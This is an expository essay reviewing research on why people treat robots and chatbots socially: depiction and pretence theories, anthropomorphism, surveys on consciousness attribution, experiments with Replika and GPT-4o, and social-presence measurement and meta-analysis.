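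A depiction represents something by the way it looks, sounds or feels. Clark and Fischer divide a depiction into three "scenes". In Michelangelo's *David*, the *base scene* is a piece of marble. The *depiction proper* is the features that people are meant to read as a man, which include the shape but not the surface damage or the pigeon droppings. The *scene depicted* is the biblical David preparing to fight Goliath. A visitor can point at the statue and truthfully say "that is marble", "that is a statue" or "that is David". Asimo, Honda's humanoid robot, is likewise a machine of metal and plastic, a figure shaped like a person, and a character called Asimo who kicks footballs.

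People looking at a statue imagine being in the scene it depicts. With a puppet or a robot, they imagine that the character has come into the room, so they can answer it. They *engage* with the character while *appreciating* that it is a depiction, just as a theater audience is horrified when Hamlet stabs Polonius but does not call an ambulance.

On this view, the denials make sense. A woman who cried at a film and later says that nobody died is neither lying nor mindless. Clark and Fischer point to an online forum for owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog. One owner wrote, "I feel I care about him as a pal", yet 75% of the postings contained words such as "toy", "battery" or "computer". This shows that owners can be attached to something they know is a machine, but not that they are pretending, since Nass and Moon also hold that people know what the thing is.

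Clark and Fischer also argue that if the response were automatic, everyone should respond, but the share of people who return a robot's greeting varies. It was 97% among children and teenagers who met a humanoid robot in one study, 78% in the concert hall and 40% for a talking wheelchair in a laboratory. In another study, Aibo greeted people who had to guide it along a route. Some asked how it was, while one man paused for two seconds and said, "Go straight."

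This argument is weaker than it looks, because people can suppress an automatic impulse, and Carl may have felt a pull to answer that he resisted. The greeting rates also come from different machines, places and age groups. They count against Reeves and Nass's claim that all people respond socially, but 78% of people could easily have the habit.

### Replies to the depiction account

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with many replies. Eng, Chi and Gray (2023), in *People treat social robots as real social agents*, argue that people treat something that moves and talks as an authentic agent with a mind. Clark and Fischer (2023), in *On depicting social agents*, answer that a robot can be "seen as" a real agent only if it isn't one, so Eng and her colleagues have in effect agreed with them. Their answer is mostly wordplay. A thirsty traveller may see a mirage as water when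 it isn't, but the mirage doesn't depict water and the traveller isn't pretending. The disagreement is about whether people are knowingly pretending when they treat a robot as an agent.

Caruana and Cross point out that in many robot experiments, a hidden operator controls the machine while participants believe it acts on its own. Those participants may be wrong about the robot's independence, but they are not pretending to believe in it.

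Bigman, Surdel and Ferguson think that people attribute traits to robots by the same processes they use for one another. People differ in how much humanity they see in strangers and pets, and they revise their view of a partner mid-conversation, so Arne's coolness and Beth's sudden change need no special theory. They concede that their approach can't explain why people seem to suspend disbelief on purpose. Clark and Fischer answer that much of the evidence for trait attribution comes from rating scales that force people to speak in metaphors. In one study, participants rated whether each gadget, such as an alarm clock that rolls away from its owner, had "a mind of its own". Clark and Fischer expect that the same people would say no if asked whether the clock literally had a mind. They are probably right, and the warning applies to any study that treats impressions as beliefs.

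The philosophers Blatter and Weber-Guskar raise a harder problem. Feelings about fiction usually influence behaviour less than feelings about real events, so people who fear the killer in a film stay in their seats. Clark and Fischer had imagined a woman, Amy, who would rush to help a man hit by a forklift truck but take her time if the truck hit the robot Asimo. Blatter and Weber-Guskar point out that this example is hypothetical, and cite reports of soldiers who risked their lives to save robots they worked with, and of a funeral for a mine-disposal robot.

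Clark and Fischer reply that emotions are real whatever their source, and that people don't always restrain their reactions, even to fiction. Clark himself yells "Watch out!" at characters in crime films on television. But shouting at a television has little consequence for him. Soldiers may have practical reasons to save a useful machine, so their case doesn't settle the matter. The depiction account would be harder to defend if people privately gave up something valuable to protect a robot they had no further use for. Blatter and Weber-Guskar suggest the account could still hold if people separate character from machine in thought but not in emotion. That version of the account would allow for an automatic response.

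Reeves would include automatic responses in the explanation. When a dinosaur appears on a cinema screen, viewers' hearts pound and their palms sweat before they interpret what they see. They then calm down by telling themselves that it's only a movie. He thinks that people have both automatic and reflective experiences with robots and switch between them, and that neither explains the other. Clark and Fischer largely accept the fast responses and treat them as part of why depictions are absorbing. Researchers still disagree about which CASA findings are automatic. A flinch happens within a second, but a student who rates a tutor on 21 adjectives has several minutes to reflect or play along.

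Bartneck, a computer scientist, argues that the pretence account cannot be tested because it has too many concepts and too few definite relations between them. That is a fair criticism of the account as a whole, but its central claim can be tested. If people are pretending, an experimenter should be able to invite some participants to play along and stop others from pretending by telling them not to bother. If both groups were equally likely to repay a robot's favour, pretence would not explain the repayment.

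### Manners learned for machines

A *script* is a learned sequence of who does what in a familiar situation, such as ordering in a restaurant. Nass and Moon assumed that a computer's cues call up scripts learned from dealing with other people. That was reasonable in the early 1990s, when few people had any practice at interacting socially with machines. In *Building a Stronger CASA* (2020), Andrew Gambino, Jesse Fox and Rabindra Ratan argue that people who have since spent years with such machines may have developed scripts specific to them, and can follow those just as mindlessly.

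In a familiar case, a man says the name of the voice assistant in his kitchen, gives it an order and walks off without a goodbye. He would not do that to his wife, but he isn't deciding to be curt. He has formed a separate habit for talking to the device.

The same explanation may fit the receptionist robot mentioned by Clark and Fischer. People who began by greeting it went on to make more small talk, disclose more about themselves and speak more politely, while the others treated it like an "information kiosk". Those who greeted it may have been using a script for people, and the others a script for machines. The blunt commands that many people give the chatbot Claude may also come from a machine script.

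The idea's weakness is that it can fit almost any behaviour unless someone describes a person's machine script in advance. In a simple version, people learn with practice to treat computers more briskly than they treat people. That conflicts with the 2004 finding that experienced users responded more warmly to a computer's flattery, but a defender could say that their script for computers included enjoying praise. To prevent such after-the-fact explanations, a researcher could record how people talk to an assistant they have owned for years, then use the recordings to predict how they will treat an unfamiliar robot. If people treated the robot as they treat a stranger, and their habits with the assistant didn't predict their behaviour, the idea would be much less convincing.

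### Media as social actors

Lombard and Xu object that CASA never had explicit propositions for researchers to test and refine. Their replacement, Media Are Social Actors (MASA), extends CASA to devices such as phones and robots and accounts for differences between users and situations. Its central concept is people's experience of a machine as an independent social entity, whether or not they are conscious of experiencing it that way.

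Lombard and Xu expect primary cues, such as a face or a human-sounding voice, to be sufficient but not necessary for a social response, and secondary cues to be neither. They ground the primary cues in evolution, and cite how readily people see a face in the front of a car. Language is only a secondary cue because its effect depends so much on the wording. They suggest that a bottle labelled "drink me" may elicit a more social reaction than one labelled "drink it".

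A response can then arise by two routes. In *mindless anthropomorphism*, a cue prompts people to treat the machine as humanlike without thinking about it. In *mindful anthropomorphism*, they do so knowingly. Nass and Moon had presented habit and anthropomorphism as rival explanations and rejected anthropomorphism, whereas Lombard and Xu treat the two as complementary. This is a sensible correction, because a tired commuter who thanks a ticket machine and a lonely man who has decided to think of his robot as company may not be responding for the same psychological reasons. It also makes the framework harder to refute, since evidence against one route does not rule out the other.

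The claim that a primary cue is sufficient is the easiest part to challenge. Many lifts announce the floors in a human-sounding voice, and few passengers reply to it. If careful measurement found no social response of any kind to such a voice, the voice would not be sufficient. Lombard and Xu could argue that the response depends on the situation, but a cue that works only in the right situation is not sufficient.

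Lombard and Xu also discuss the *uncanny valley*, the revulsion people feel at a machine that looks almost human. They argue that humanlike shape can still be a primary cue, because eeriness is itself a sign of a strong social experience. But if both attraction and disgust support the framework, it is hard to test. Johnson and Gardner met the same difficulty when their students turned against a computer teammate. Lombard and Xu would need to predict which machines will attract people and which will repel them.

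### The failed politeness replication

Heyselaar's students rated their computer tutor no more kindly when the tutor itself asked the questions. This result weakens the evolved-brain claim most. Brains did not change between the early 1990s and 2022, so a response built into them should have survived. Anyone who says that experience with computers makes no difference cannot explain the change by computers having lost their novelty. The experiment's limits leave room for a small effect, but that would give little support to a law that media equal real life.

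The result deprives Nass and Moon of the first premise in the argument that made CASA famous. The program gave the same cues, and Dutch students presumably still had habits of politeness for it to trigger. However, people can stop applying a habit to a particular target, as they stop waving at a neighbour who never waves back. The general idea of mindlessness therefore survives if its supporters give up the claim that any computer can trigger social habits.

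The machine-script view fits the result best, since students who have filled in hundreds of online feedback forms have a script for doing so that involves no tact. But Heyselaar did not measure her students' habits with machines, and the result would look the same if the original effect had been a fluke.

The replication is only weak evidence against Clark and Fischer's account. The tutor had no name, face or voice, so it hardly depicted anyone, and students had no character to play along with. But the account has trouble with the original finding for the same reason. If a plain desktop computer depicts nobody, pretence can't explain why students in the 1990s were polite to it.

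The failure is also partly consistent with Lombard and Xu's account, because the tutor used language and offered no primary cue. However, they expect responsiveness alone to be enough for a social response. If a tutor that seemed to adapt its lesson to each student counts as responsive, then a cue they consider sufficient produced no measurable politeness, and they would have to show that the students responded socially in some other way.

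## Anthropomorphism: attributing a mind to a machine

The belief that a computer is human, which Nass and Moon ruled out, is only the strongest form of anthropomorphism. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) defines anthropomorphism as the tendency to attribute humanlike characteristics, motivations, intentions or emotions to nonhuman things. A man who says his car hates cold mornings is anthropomorphizing in this sense, even though he knows it is a car.

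People can attribute a mind to a machine without responding to it socially, and the reverse. A driver who mutters "thanks" when the satnav announces his arrival may not attribute a mind to it. On the habit account, the students at Stanford were also polite to the computer without attributing a mind to it. A chess player who thinks the program "wants" her queen has attributed a wish to it, but she may play it for years without being polite to it.

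*Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (2026) uses "anthropomorphism" only for what the user infers, so a chatty style or a humanlike face is not anthropomorphism in itself. Lombard and Xu similarly separate a cue from the meaning people take from it.

### Two triangles and a disc

The simplest demonstration that people attribute minds on thin evidence is a two-and-a-half-minute film. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, moved cardboard shapes around on a glass plate and photographed them one frame at a time. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap like a door.

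They showed the film twice to 34 women students and asked them only to write down what happened. One described it in geometrical terms, but even she called the large triangle "he" at the end. The other 33 saw living beings, mostly people, though two saw birds. In one typical story, a man has arranged to meet a girl, who turns up with another man. The men fight while she hides in the house, and when the couple get away, the first man breaks down the walls in a rage.

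A second group of 36 students was told to treat the shapes as people. All but one described the large triangle as aggressive or something similar, and half explained the fight as two men quarrelling over a woman. One student thought the large triangle was an angry mother whose two children had come home late. These students were also asked "What kind of a person is the big triangle?", so only the first group's answers show that people see characters in the film without a hint.

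A third group of 44 watched the film backwards. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories had little in common. One was about a prisoner and his executioner, and another was about parents arguing over a child. The plot affected which people viewers saw, but not their tendency to see people.

Heider and Simmel's explanation begins with what viewers see as the source of a movement. The door moves only when a shape is touching it, while the shapes also move by themselves, so everyone saw the shapes opening the door rather than the door pushing the shapes. Viewers then infer a motive for each source of movement from whatever else is happening. Because the triangles were fighting outside, the disc seemed to enter the house to hide. A dog running behind a rabbit seems to be chasing it, but when a small rabbit runs behind a big one, the big one seems to be leading. Motives let viewers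 explain a string of otherwise unrelated movements by a few lasting facts, such as that the large triangle is a bully.

None of this required the students to believe that cardboard can be angry. Heider and Simmel used words like "fight" and "chases" in their own list of scenes, because a purely geometric description would have been too hard to follow. So the words people use about a machine are poor evidence of what they believe about it. *The Embodied Hijack* (2026) cites a systematic review that found users consistently attribute beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial systems while acknowledging that these systems have none.

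### Three reasons to see a mind

Nearly everybody who watched the film forwards saw the same bully, but people differ widely in how much mind they see in a machine. Epley and his colleagues proposed a three-part theory to explain when people anthropomorphize and when they don't.

*Elicited agent knowledge* is the knowledge that comes to mind when someone meets an unfamiliar thing. People learn what it is like to be human early and in great detail, so that knowledge comes to mind most easily, and they apply it if the thing seems similar enough to a person. They are more likely to do this with a robot that has a humanlike shape, a voice or gestures, or that seems to belong to their own group. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me?*, an article on Epley's research, adds that people can understand other things only through human knowledge.

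*Effectance motivation* is the wish to understand things well enough to deal with them competently. It should be strongest when people are anxious about what a thing will do, or when a lot depends on predicting it. Assuming that the thing has goals helps them predict it, and this works rather well with chatbots. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) points out that someone who wants to know what ChatGPT will say can imagine a helpful, honest and harmless assistant with matching beliefs and goals.

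*Sociality motivation* is the need for company. People who want human contact and can't get it may look for it elsewhere, and they may attribute a mind to a thing because it would offer little company without one.

Suppose Ruth, a bookkeeper who has just moved to a town where she knows nobody, begins using a chatbot at work. It writes fluently and calls itself "I", as her colleagues do in their emails, so she reads "I see what you mean" as if one of them had written it. On Thursday it contradicts what it told her on Tuesday about a tax rule. She has a deadline and needs to know whether this will happen again, and the explanation that comes most easily is a human one, that it would rather agree with her than admit it isn't sure. That evening, with nobody to phone, she tells it about a row with her landlord. It replies that this sounds exhausting, and she would like somebody to really think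 so.

According to the theory, several changes could weaken Ruth's impression. A program that filled in tax forms without writing a word would not remind her of a colleague. If she learned how a language model produces text, she would have another explanation for the conflicting answers. If her sister came to stay, she might not open the chatbot in the evening. The theory therefore predicts that Ruth and a sociable programmer will form different impressions of the same chatbot. If the impression were only a habit triggered by a few cues, there would be much less reason to expect a difference.

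Epley thinks such perceptions can be more than a figure of speech. Chicago Booth describes research in which thinking about objects activated the same parts of the brain that people use to infer one another's mental states. That is good evidence that people were reasoning about a mind, but weaker evidence that they believed the objects had one, since readers presumably use much the same parts of the brain to follow the motives of a character in a novel.

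### Agency and experience

People can attribute some parts of a mind and not others. In 2007 the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published a survey in which people compared characters such as a baby, a robot and God on a range of mental capacities. The answers varied mainly along two dimensions, *experience* (the capacity to feel) and *agency* (the capacity to plan and act). People gave the baby a lot of experience and little agency, and God the opposite. They gave the robot some agency and hardly any experience.

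Researchers now ask versions of these questions about chatbots. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, measured experience by asking whether a chatbot can feel pain, fear, hunger, love, anger and pleasure. They measured agency by asking whether it can plan, control itself, remember, and act morally or immorally. Agreeing that a chatbot can feel hunger involves a lot of anthropomorphism, much more than agreeing that it can remember, because a chatbot that stores earlier conversations does remember them in one ordinary sense of the word.

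*Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2014) connects these dimensions with two of Epley's factors, the need for company and the wish to predict. Somebody who wants a friend cares whether the other party has feelings, while somebody watching an enemy mostly needs to know what the enemy is planning. On this view, Ruth would credit the chatbot with plans while she worries about her deadline and with sympathy in the evening.

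The distinction also matters for trust. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) distinguishes attributing emotions and consciousness to a chatbot from attributing intelligence to it. In the paper's preregistered experiment, the two kinds of attribution were related differently to how much people trusted a model's advice. An overall score for "anthropomorphism" can therefore hide this difference.

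### Do people think chatbots are conscious?

*AI models as consciousness attributors* (2026) distinguishes whether a chatbot is conscious from whether people say it is. Surveys can answer only the second question. In 2024 Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published a survey of 300 Americans, who read a short description of ChatGPT and then answered questions about its mental states. According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, 67% thought ChatGPT might be self-aware or phenomenally conscious, meaning that it might feel like something to be ChatGPT.

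Other polls seem to contradict this. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reviews several and concludes that most people do not think current AI systems have subjective experience, though they don't rule it out for future ones. The form of the question probably explains much of the gap. Someone who thinks ChatGPT is very unlikely to be conscious will say no to a yes-or-no question, but on a scale she may choose a point just above the bottom, which counts as attributing some consciousness to it. Colombatto told Imprint's *Tool or conscious entity?* that the answers ranged from a little consciousness to as much as a human has, so the 67% includes people with very different views who all answered above zero.

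According to *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, most academic experts think current AI systems are not conscious but are less sure about future ones. In one poll of philosophers, 39% accepted or leaned toward the view that future systems could be conscious, and 27% rejected it or leaned against it. Someone who gives ChatGPT a low but positive score for consciousness is not obviously being naive.

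A much larger study shows how much the answers depend on how people are asked. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. The participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, and the researchers had instructed it not to claim to be human. On five-point scales, 75% then rated it as conscious, 78% as empathetic and 90% as intelligent. When asked in an open question what had made the chatbot seem human or not, about a third mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% whether it understood their point of view, 22% how fast it replied, and fewer than 0.5% consciousness.

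Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that people anthropomorphize the chatbot because of how it writes and responds, not because of an illusion of sentience. The ratings probably do overstate what people believe, since a question about consciousness suggests the idea to them. But answers to the open question can't show that people don't believe the chatbot is conscious. If asked what made a voice on the phone sound human, people would mention its tone and timing, not the speaker's consciousness, though they would all be certain she was conscious. Neither measure captures a fully considered belief, which would require asking people what they meant by "conscious" and whether they would stand by their answer.

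Some features of a chatbot's replies make people more likely to call it conscious. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (2026) lists an emotional tone, references to its own past and remarks such as "I might be wrong". *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which self-reflection and emotion mattered more than apparent knowledge. But the same feature raised some people's ratings and lowered others'. For example, some readers may take "I'm sad to hear that" as a sign of feeling, while others see a scripted reply.

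Technical knowledge does not reliably prevent people from attributing a mind to a machine. In 2022 a Google engineer said that LaMDA, the company's internal chatbot, was sentient because it could discuss emotions, morality and its own self-awareness. Google and the scientific community rejected the claim.

Familiarity doesn't clearly reduce attribution either. Colombatto and Fleming expected heavier users of ChatGPT to attribute less consciousness to it, but people more familiar with it attributed more. In the ten-country study, light and heavy users of AI anthropomorphized it to about the same degree. These results fit poorly with the effectance part of Epley's theory, because people who have used a chatbot for a year should find it easier to predict and have less need to explain it by attributing a mind to it. The theory's defenders could reply that people who attribute a mind to a chatbot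 use it more, which would offset any decline caused by familiarity. A survey taken at a single time can't separate these possibilities.

### Three weeks with Replika

Guingrich and Graziano recruited 183 adults online and randomly assigned each to one of two tasks, to do for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. One group chatted by text with Replika, a popular companion chatbot. The other played the *New York Times* word games Wordle, Connections and the Mini Crossword. Participants sent in screenshots as proof that they had done the task and filled in surveys on days 1, 7, 14 and 21. Of the 155 who finished, 78 had used Replika and 77 had played the games.

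The two groups did not differ in loneliness, social health or how much they thought the task had affected their relationships. The Replika users reported a stronger desire for company on days 7 and 14 (about 1.9 on a five-point scale, against 1.5 for the players), but not at the end, on day 21. Because participants were assigned to the groups at random, this is fairly good evidence that Replika caused the difference. It also runs against the worry that chatting with a machine satisfies people's desire for human company.

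The study also tested whether the need for company causes anthropomorphism. In earlier research by Epley and others, lonelier people anthropomorphized gadgets more, and in an experiment by Eyssel and Reich, people who had just written about feeling lonely anthropomorphized a robot more. Guingrich and Graziano found almost no correlation between loneliness on day 1 and later anthropomorphism of Replika (0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). However, how much people said on day 1 that they wanted company, support or someone to talk to at that moment did predict anthropomorphism, with a correlation of 0.40.

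Loneliness differs from wanting company, since someone who has been lonely for years may distrust other people and no longer seek them out. The result supports the theory as Epley and his colleagues stated it in 2007, because that theory concerns the desire for contact rather than the lack of it. It gives less support to the common idea that lonely people become attached to machines.

To the researchers' surprise, players also attributed some mental states to the word games, perhaps because a puzzle can feel like an opponent. But the correlation between players' desire for company and how much mind they saw in the games was only 0.07. With groups of this size, chance would produce a gap as large as that between 0.40 and 0.07 only about one time in thirty. So the desire for company probably matters more when the machine can hold a conversation, though I would want to see the result repeated.

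Unlike typical companion users, the participants had not gone looking for a companion. Four weeks after the study, 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered a follow-up survey were still using the app, while 40 of the 65 players were still playing the games.

### What a mediation result shows

People who anthropomorphized Replika more also said that it had affected their social lives more, usually for the better. Guingrich and Graziano propose a chain in which wanting company leads people to anthropomorphize the chatbot, and anthropomorphizing it makes the chatbot matter more to their relationships. They tested it with a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through something in between. Leaving out constants and random error, the model has two equations:

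anthropomorphism = *a* × desire for company

social impact = *c* × desire for company + *b* × anthropomorphism

Replika users who scored one point higher on the desire for company rated the chatbot 0.54 points higher on anthropomorphism (*a*), and each point of anthropomorphism went with 0.30 more impact (*b*). The indirect effect through anthropomorphism is therefore 0.54 × 0.30, or 0.16. Adding the direct effect of 0.13 (*c*) gives a total of 0.29, so a little over half of the link between the desire for company and impact runs through anthropomorphism. The uncertainty is large, since the data are compatible with an indirect effect anywhere from 0.03 to 0.33.

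The equations describe how scores go together, and they would fit just as well if the causes were different. The study randomly assigned who used Replika, but not who wanted company or who saw a mind in the chatbot, so the results among Replika users are correlational. People who felt the chats had helped them may have come to see the chatbot as more human as a result. Enthusiasm for AI could also have raised both scores, and in further analyses participants' general attitudes to AI also predicted how much they anthropomorphized.

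Participants reported their desire for company on day 1, before they knew which task they would get, so seeing a mind in Replika can't have caused it. The later surveys measured anthropomorphism and social impact together, so the timing doesn't show which came first.

The word-game results also cast doubt on the step from anthropomorphism to impact. Among the players *b* was 0.31, almost the same as among the Replika users, yet it is hard to believe that seeing a mind in Wordle changes how someone gets on with their family. Some people give higher ratings than others whatever the question, and this could produce much of the link in both groups. The step from desire for company to anthropomorphism looks sounder, because the same rating habit should have linked those two among the players, and it didn't.

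Social impact was also measured only by the participants' own opinion of what the task had done for them. On the separate 18-item scale of social health, people who anthropomorphized Replika more scored no better or worse. A stronger test of the chain would be to give some people a more humanlike version of the same chatbot, so that they anthropomorphize it more, and check whether anything else changes.

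### The same chatbot in different countries

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues ran that kind of experiment, though they measured trust and engagement, not family life. They had already surveyed people in ten countries, who rated GPT-4o on a scale from 1 (completely machinelike) to 5 (completely humanlike). The average rating was 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The difference is more than half a standard deviation, a medium effect. Some of it may arise because people in some countries are more willing than others to choose the top number on a rating scale.

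Ratings also varied among individual adults. Men and women gave similar ratings, but ratings rose with age up to about 50 and then fell. This doesn't fit the idea that either people who grew up with computers or people who didn't are especially prone to see them as human.

The researchers recruited 2,400 people for the experiment, 400 each from Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. They varied the chatbot's design and its sociability. The humanlike design had a human emoji, a name such as Alex, an informal style and uneven response times, while the machinelike design had a robot emoji and a neutral, consistent style. The sociable chatbot showed warmth and empathy and asked friendly follow-up questions, while the less sociable one kept to the facts. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

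The version with both sets of humanlike features scored 0.39 points higher on the humanlike scale than the version with neither. Each set alone added about 0.2. The changes had no significant effect on how intelligent or competent people thought the chatbot was. This modestly supports Epley's claim that resemblance to people matters. A chatbot with a name and a casual style really is more humanlike in its manner, so part of the 0.39 comes from people noticing what the designers had done. The consciousness rating, which is closer to an inference about a mind, did not change significantly.

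Many writers on AI ethics worry that humanlike design makes people trust a machine too much. To measure trust as behaviour, the researchers had participants play a game with real stakes in which they could entrust the chatbot with up to 100 points. People entrusted the most and least humanlike versions with practically the same number of points (*d* = 0.002), and the groups were large enough to rule out even a small effect of 0.2. Humanlike design increased engagement, measured by the number of messages people sent, with an effect of about 0.25, but the humanlike chatbot also wrote more, which may have encouraged people to write more back.

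Some countries differed from the average. In Brazil, humanlike features made people more inclined to use the AI again, see it as a friend and say they trusted it. In Japan, the chatbot with the humanlike design but without the warmth had the opposite effect on all three. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people used to humanlike machines may be quicker to notice when one is inauthentic. A simpler possibility is that slang and emojis from a stranger seem rude in Japanese, so people may have been reacting more to bad manners than to any impression of a mind.

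These national results are much less certain than the overall ones, partly because each version of the chatbot had only about 100 users in each country. The researchers also made 108 comparisons, testing three humanlike versions against the plain one on six outcomes in six countries. If humanlike design had no effect anywhere, about five comparisons would still come out significant by chance. The researchers rightly call the country findings exploratory. The result for trust across all six countries is firmer, but it comes from a short chat about everyday subjects, and people may respond differently to a humanlike chatbot when they ask it about a health worry or a debt.

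## Social presence: the feeling that someone is there

Social presence is the feeling of being with another social being while interacting through or with a technology. Researchers often use it to explain why a voice or a friendly style makes people like a machine more. The term is older than CASA and originally described communication between people over telephones and television links.

### From the telephone to the person using it

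John Short, Ederyn Williams and Bruce Christie introduced the term "social presence" in their 1976 book *The Social Psychology of Telecommunications* to describe how strongly the other party in a conversation stands out as a real person. They treated it as a quality of the medium, which has more social presence the more it conveys of people's faces, gaze, posture and dress. In their view, a television link has more social presence than a telephone line, whoever is using it. To measure it, they asked people to rate a medium on scales between opposites such as "cold" and "warm" or "impersonal" and "personal".

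In *Social Presence Theory and Implications for Interaction and Collaborative Learning*, Gunawardena (1995) gives an example that is hard to reconcile with the view that the medium alone determines social presence. A caller can choose to sound aloof or chummy over the same telephone line. She also asked graduate students at several universities to rate the email discussions they had just taken part in, and they found them interactive and stimulating even though they were text-only. Gunawardena concluded that presence depends heavily on how the participants treat one another. The students were discussing distance education, so they may have rated the medium more favorably than most people would have in 1993.

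Walther (1992) suggested that groups that meet by computer may become as close as groups that meet in person, but more slowly, because people need time to put into words what they would otherwise show with a nod or a smile. People had already begun to convey expressions in text by making what Gunawardena calls "contrived sideways faces" out of punctuation marks.

Later researchers treated presence as an experience of the user rather than a property of the medium. Biocca, Harms and Burgoon (2003), in *Toward a More Robust Theory and Measure of Social Presence*, called for a broader theory that could support better measures. Biocca described presence as the sense of "being with another", which depends on how easily one seems to access the other's thoughts and intentions. Kwan Min Lee's 2004 definition covers people's experience of virtual social actors "as actual social actors". A virtual actor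 may represent a real person, like a colleague's image on a video call, or be wholly artificial, like a character in a game.

Short and his colleagues always had a person at the other end of the conversation and asked how much of that person came across. Lee's definition doesn't require a person there, so a woman typing to a chatbot can feel as much presence as a woman talking to her sister on the telephone.

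Oh, Bailenson and Welch (2018), in *A Systematic Review of Social Presence*, separate social presence from two other feelings that virtual reality can produce. *Telepresence* is the feeling of being in the place that the technology shows. *Self-presence* is the feeling that a virtual body is one's own. A visitor to a virtual café may feel that she is in a café, that the hands in front of her are hers, and that the waiter has seen her come in, but she could have any one of these feelings without the others. A deserted virtual beach can produce strong telepresence and no social presence. A text chatbot can produce social presence, although hardly anyone feels transported to another place by a chat window.

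### What a high score means

Harms and Biocca (2004), in *Internal Consistency and Reliability of the Networked Minds Measure of Social Presence*, turned the newer idea of presence into a questionnaire. They started with 88 statements and kept 36, in six groups of six. The groups cover noticing each other, paying attention, understanding each other's messages and feelings, and affecting each other's moods and behaviour. Two of the statements are "(My partner) noticed me" and "I could tell how (my partner) felt".

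Harms and Biocca tested their questionnaire on 240 students, who each spent five minutes getting to know someone they took to be another student. The students were randomly assigned to meet in person, type on AOL Instant Messenger or talk over a video link. Those who met in person gave higher ratings than the others on four of the questionnaire's six groups of statements. For example, their average rating for noticing each other was 5.1 out of 7, against 4.5 for the two technologies combined. But students on the video link did not score significantly higher than those who typed on any of the six, and those who typed scored higher on understanding their partner's messages and feelings. Harms and Biocca acknowledge that either the questionnaire is too blunt or the theory is wrong about media. Familiarity may also have played a part, because over 95% of the students had used the messaging program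 before and most had never used the video one.

All of those students had a human partner, and the statements are harder to interpret when the partner is a program. Suppose a man has just changed a flight with an airline's chatbot, and a researcher asks him whether his partner noticed him. He gives it a six because it answered every message within seconds and quoted his booking number, but he may mean only that it detected his messages, as an automatic door detects a person. For "I could tell how (my partner) felt", he gives it a five because the chatbot wrote "I'm so sorry about the delay!" He may mean that the program was sorry, or only that the sentence expressed regret, much as a reader can tell how a character in a novel feels.

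A respondent who is certain that the program feels nothing can't accurately rate a statement about knowing how it felt. A rating of one would mean that he couldn't tell how it felt, which isn't his view. Adding up the 36 answers also combines statements that imply the partner has a mind with statements that don't, such as "I remained focused on (my partner) throughout our interaction", which someone could truthfully say about a crossword.

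So a presence score records an impression, and it can be high even when the person doesn't believe, on reflection, that somebody is there. Oh and colleagues list twelve comparisons between participants who thought a person controlled an on-screen character and participants who thought a program did. Believing that a person was in control raised presence in six of them and made no significant difference in the other six. If the scores mainly reflected a belief that somebody was there, participants who thought they were dealing with a program should have given lower scores more consistently. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025) suggest that customers who deal with automated agents have both a sense of a humanlike partner and a sense of a machine. That fits the airline passenger, who knows throughout that he is typing to a program.

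### Which cues raise it

Oh and colleagues collected 233 findings from 152 studies on what affects social presence. Interactivity was one of the most consistent factors. In 13 of 15 comparisons, people felt more presence when the technology was more interactive, for example when a virtual character reacted to them. Touch feedback, such as feeling a partner's pull on a virtual object that both are moving, increased presence in 9 of 10 comparisons.

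Characters that looked back at people raised the sense of presence in five of seven comparisons, while more realistic-looking characters raised it in only one of four. All five studies that compared a desktop screen with a virtual-reality headset found no difference in presence, which counts against the idea that presence is a property of the medium. In two experiments by Lee and Nass, listeners to online product reviews felt more presence when several voices read the reviews than when one voice read them all. This fits the earlier finding that people treat different voices as different parties.

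A count like this gives a study of 20 people the same weight as a study of 600, and it doesn't show how large the effects are. Many of the findings also concern people who were talking with other people through a technology. A meta-analysis deals with the first two problems by averaging the effects and giving larger studies more weight.

Xu, Chen and You (2023), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot*, pooled 25 effects on social presence from robot studies with 2,498 people. They counted voice assistants and on-screen agents as robots. Each effect compares a more humanlike version of a cue with a more machinelike one. The average effect was small, about *d* = 0.35. An experiment needs roughly 130 people per group to detect an effect of that size reliably, but these studies averaged 100 people in total, which helps explain why individual studies often disagree.

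Xu and colleagues also pooled 44 effects on trust, with 4,147 people. The table gives the average for each kind of cue, converted to *d*. Some studies reported only that a result was not significant, without figures. Xu and colleagues calculated the averages both with these results counted as zero and with them left out, which gives the ranges.

| Cue made more humanlike | Effect on social presence (*d*) | Number of effects (people) | Effect on trust (*d*) | Number of effects (people) |
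|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.13 to 0.16 | 4 (239) | 0.21 to 0.24 | 13 (912) |
| Language | 0.24 | 5 (627) | 0.46 | 7 (510) |
| Voice | 0.32 | 7 (1,215) | 0.26 | 8 (1,456) |
| Movement | 0.49 to 0.62 | 4 (230) | 0.41 to 0.65 | 8 (567) |
| Face and gaze | 1.92 | 1 (24) | 0.35 to 0.58 | 6 (473) |

The largest figures for presence rest on the least evidence. The one effect for faces comes from a 2020 paper by Terzioğlu and colleagues, in which 24 people saw a robot arm with or without a simulated gaze. Three of the four effects for movement come from the same paper and the same type of robot. The fourth, from an experiment in which 110 people saw a robot called Alpha either gesture or move without gesturing, was close to zero. The confidence interval for movement includes zero. Movement may well be a strong cue, as Heider and Simmel's cardboard triangles would suggest, but evidence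 mostly from one type of robot arm is a narrow basis for ranking it above a human voice.
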